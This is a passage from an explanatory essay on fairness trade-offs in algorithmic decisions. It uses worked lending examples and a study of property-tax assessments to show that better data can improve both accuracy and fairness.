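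The audit covers only one lender, and its profit test can't detect every kind of discrimination. For example, a lender could turn away creditworthy Black applicants at random and price the remaining loans correctly, and its returns would look fair. Estimating race from names may also understate the true differences. Still, the result shows that a lender's mistake can also favour a disadvantaged group, whereas the British lender's examiners turned away unusually profitable immigrants.

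### The assumption that data and models stay fixed

Coots and colleagues removed the error by giving the model more information. The proof that a constraint can't raise the objective doesn't cover this, because it compares rules within one fixed set. That set depends on what the firm knows about people and on the kind of model it uses. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't include fixed data and models among their four assumptions, but they point out that trade-offs often arise because a firm keeps using the same flawed data.

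Let $a$ and $f$ again be the best rule and the best fair rule with the firm's present data, and let $a^+$ and $f^+$ be the best ones after it collects more. The firm can always ignore the new data, so if it has enough records to use them properly,

$$V(a^+) \ge V(a), \qquad V(f^+) \ge V(f), \qquad V(f^+) \le V(a^+).$$

The last inequality follows from the original proof, applied to the new set of rules. $V(f^+)$ can still be higher than $V(a)$, so a firm that gets better data and adopts a fairness constraint at the same time can earn more than before, although the constraint still reduces its profit.

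Suppose the original lender can again buy data that splits group B's 75% band evenly into people at 90% and people at 60%, or else data that splits group A's 60% band into 200 people at 90% and 200 at 30%. The table excludes the price of the data.

| Data | Gap without a constraint | Profit without a constraint | Profit under parity | Cost of parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present data | A ahead by 30 points | $45,000 | $37,500 | $7,500 |
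| Better data on group B | B ahead by 5 points | $62,500 | $60,000 | $2,500 |
| Better data on group A | A ahead by 50 points | $55,000 | $42,500 | $12,500 |

If the lender bought the data on group B and adopted parity in the same year, its profit would rise from $45,000 to $60,000. The data would add $17,500 and parity would take away $2,500, but a manager who saw only the total might credit parity with the $15,000 increase. Buying the data on group A would also raise profit, but it would widen the approval gap and make parity more expensive. Better data always raise this lender's profit, but their effect on fairness depends on which group they describe.

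A more flexible model can sometimes serve both groups when a simpler one can't fit both well, but it may overfit. De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest collecting extra information only where it is most useful. For example, if people in one group often have no conventional credit history, a lender could spend a limited budget on checking other financial records for some of them.

### Better data and fairer property taxes

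Property taxes provide a large test of what better data can do. American counties usually tax a home in proportion to an official estimate of its market value. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied these estimates using 26 million home sales between 2018 and 2023, from about 95% of counties. They called a county's assessments unfair if regressive, meaning that owners of cheaper homes paid a higher share of their home's value in tax. By one measure, assessments were regressive in 98% of counties.

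Poor information is a major cause. Suppose a county taxes three homes, worth $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000, at 1% of their assessed value. An assessor who can't tell them apart assesses each at their average value, $200,000. Every owner then pays $2,000, which is 2% of the cheapest home's value but only 0.67% of the most expensive one's. If the assessor learns the homes' floor areas and revises the assessments to $130,000, $200,000 and $270,000, the cheapest home's rate falls to 1.3% and the most expensive one's rises to 0.9%. The added data makes the assessments both more accurate and less regressive.

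More accurate assessments don't have to be fairer, though. Let $s$ be the logarithm of a home's sale price and $a$ the logarithm of its assessed value. Let $\beta$ be the slope of a line that predicts $a-s$ from $s$. The slope is zero for a proportional tax and negative for a regressive one. If models 1 and 2 have the same average error,

$$\beta_2-\beta_1 = \frac{\big[\mathrm{Var}(a_2)-\mathrm{Var}(a_1)\big] + \big[\mathrm{MSE}_1-\mathrm{MSE}_2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(s)},$$

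where MSE is the mean squared error. If model 2 is more accurate, the second bracket is positive, which makes the tax less regressive. But if its assessments also vary much less from home to home, the first bracket can be negative enough to cancel that gain. New information usually makes assessments vary more, because they no longer cluster around the average.

Appeals can make property assessments more accurate but less fair. Suppose a county assesses a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $300,000 home at $330,000, and taxes assessed value at 1%. If only the owner of the expensive home appeals and gets the correct value, the assessments become more accurate on average. That owner's tax falls from 1.1% to 1% of the home's true value, while the other owner still pays 1.2%. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of homes in the most expensive fifth appealed four times as often as those in the cheapest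 fifth.

Smith and colleagues ran two tests to see what usually happens when a model gets more information. In the first, they compared a model that predicted sale prices from three features of each home, such as size and age, with one that used every available feature. In the second, they added census data about each neighbourhood, such as income and education but not race, to the counties' existing assessments. For this test, they excluded states that cap yearly increases in assessments. In both tests, they trained the models on earlier sales and measured accuracy and fairness on the latest year.

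| Information added | Counties tested | Significant changes in accuracy and fairness | Both improved | One improved and the other worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More features of each home | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data on neighbourhoods | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

In most counties the extra information made no clear difference, but where it did, it almost always improved both accuracy and fairness. The second test is more relevant to policy because it starts from what counties do now, and in that test about one county in seven gained on both measures. On average, the census data also lowered assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black. Smith and colleagues had no data on individual owners' race, so they can't say whether Black owners would pay less.

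Neither test included a fairness constraint. Smith and colleagues compared models with less information ($a$) to models with more ($a^+$). The better-informed models were both more accurate and fairer because the original models were well below the Pareto frontier. To measure the cost of a constraint, they would have had to train the better-informed model again with a limit on regressivity ($f^+$) and compare it with $a^+$. They acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already work close to the frontier.

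Many assessors still have a lot of room to improve how they value homes. In a 2019 survey by their professional association, only 16% of offices used statistical models for this, and the most common reason for not using them was a belief that existing methods worked at least as well. A bank that has spent years refining its credit model may have fewer easy improvements left.

The definition of fairness also makes joint gains easier to achieve in property tax than in lending. If every assessment equalled the home's market value, the tax would be exactly proportional, so perfect accuracy would mean perfect fairness. In lending, perfectly accurate predictions can still violate demographic parity. Counties don't set assessments to make a profit, so the study doesn't show how much money a business could gain from better data. A lender can find out by training four versions of its model, with and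 without the new data and with and without the fairness constraint, and comparing their profits on later loans.
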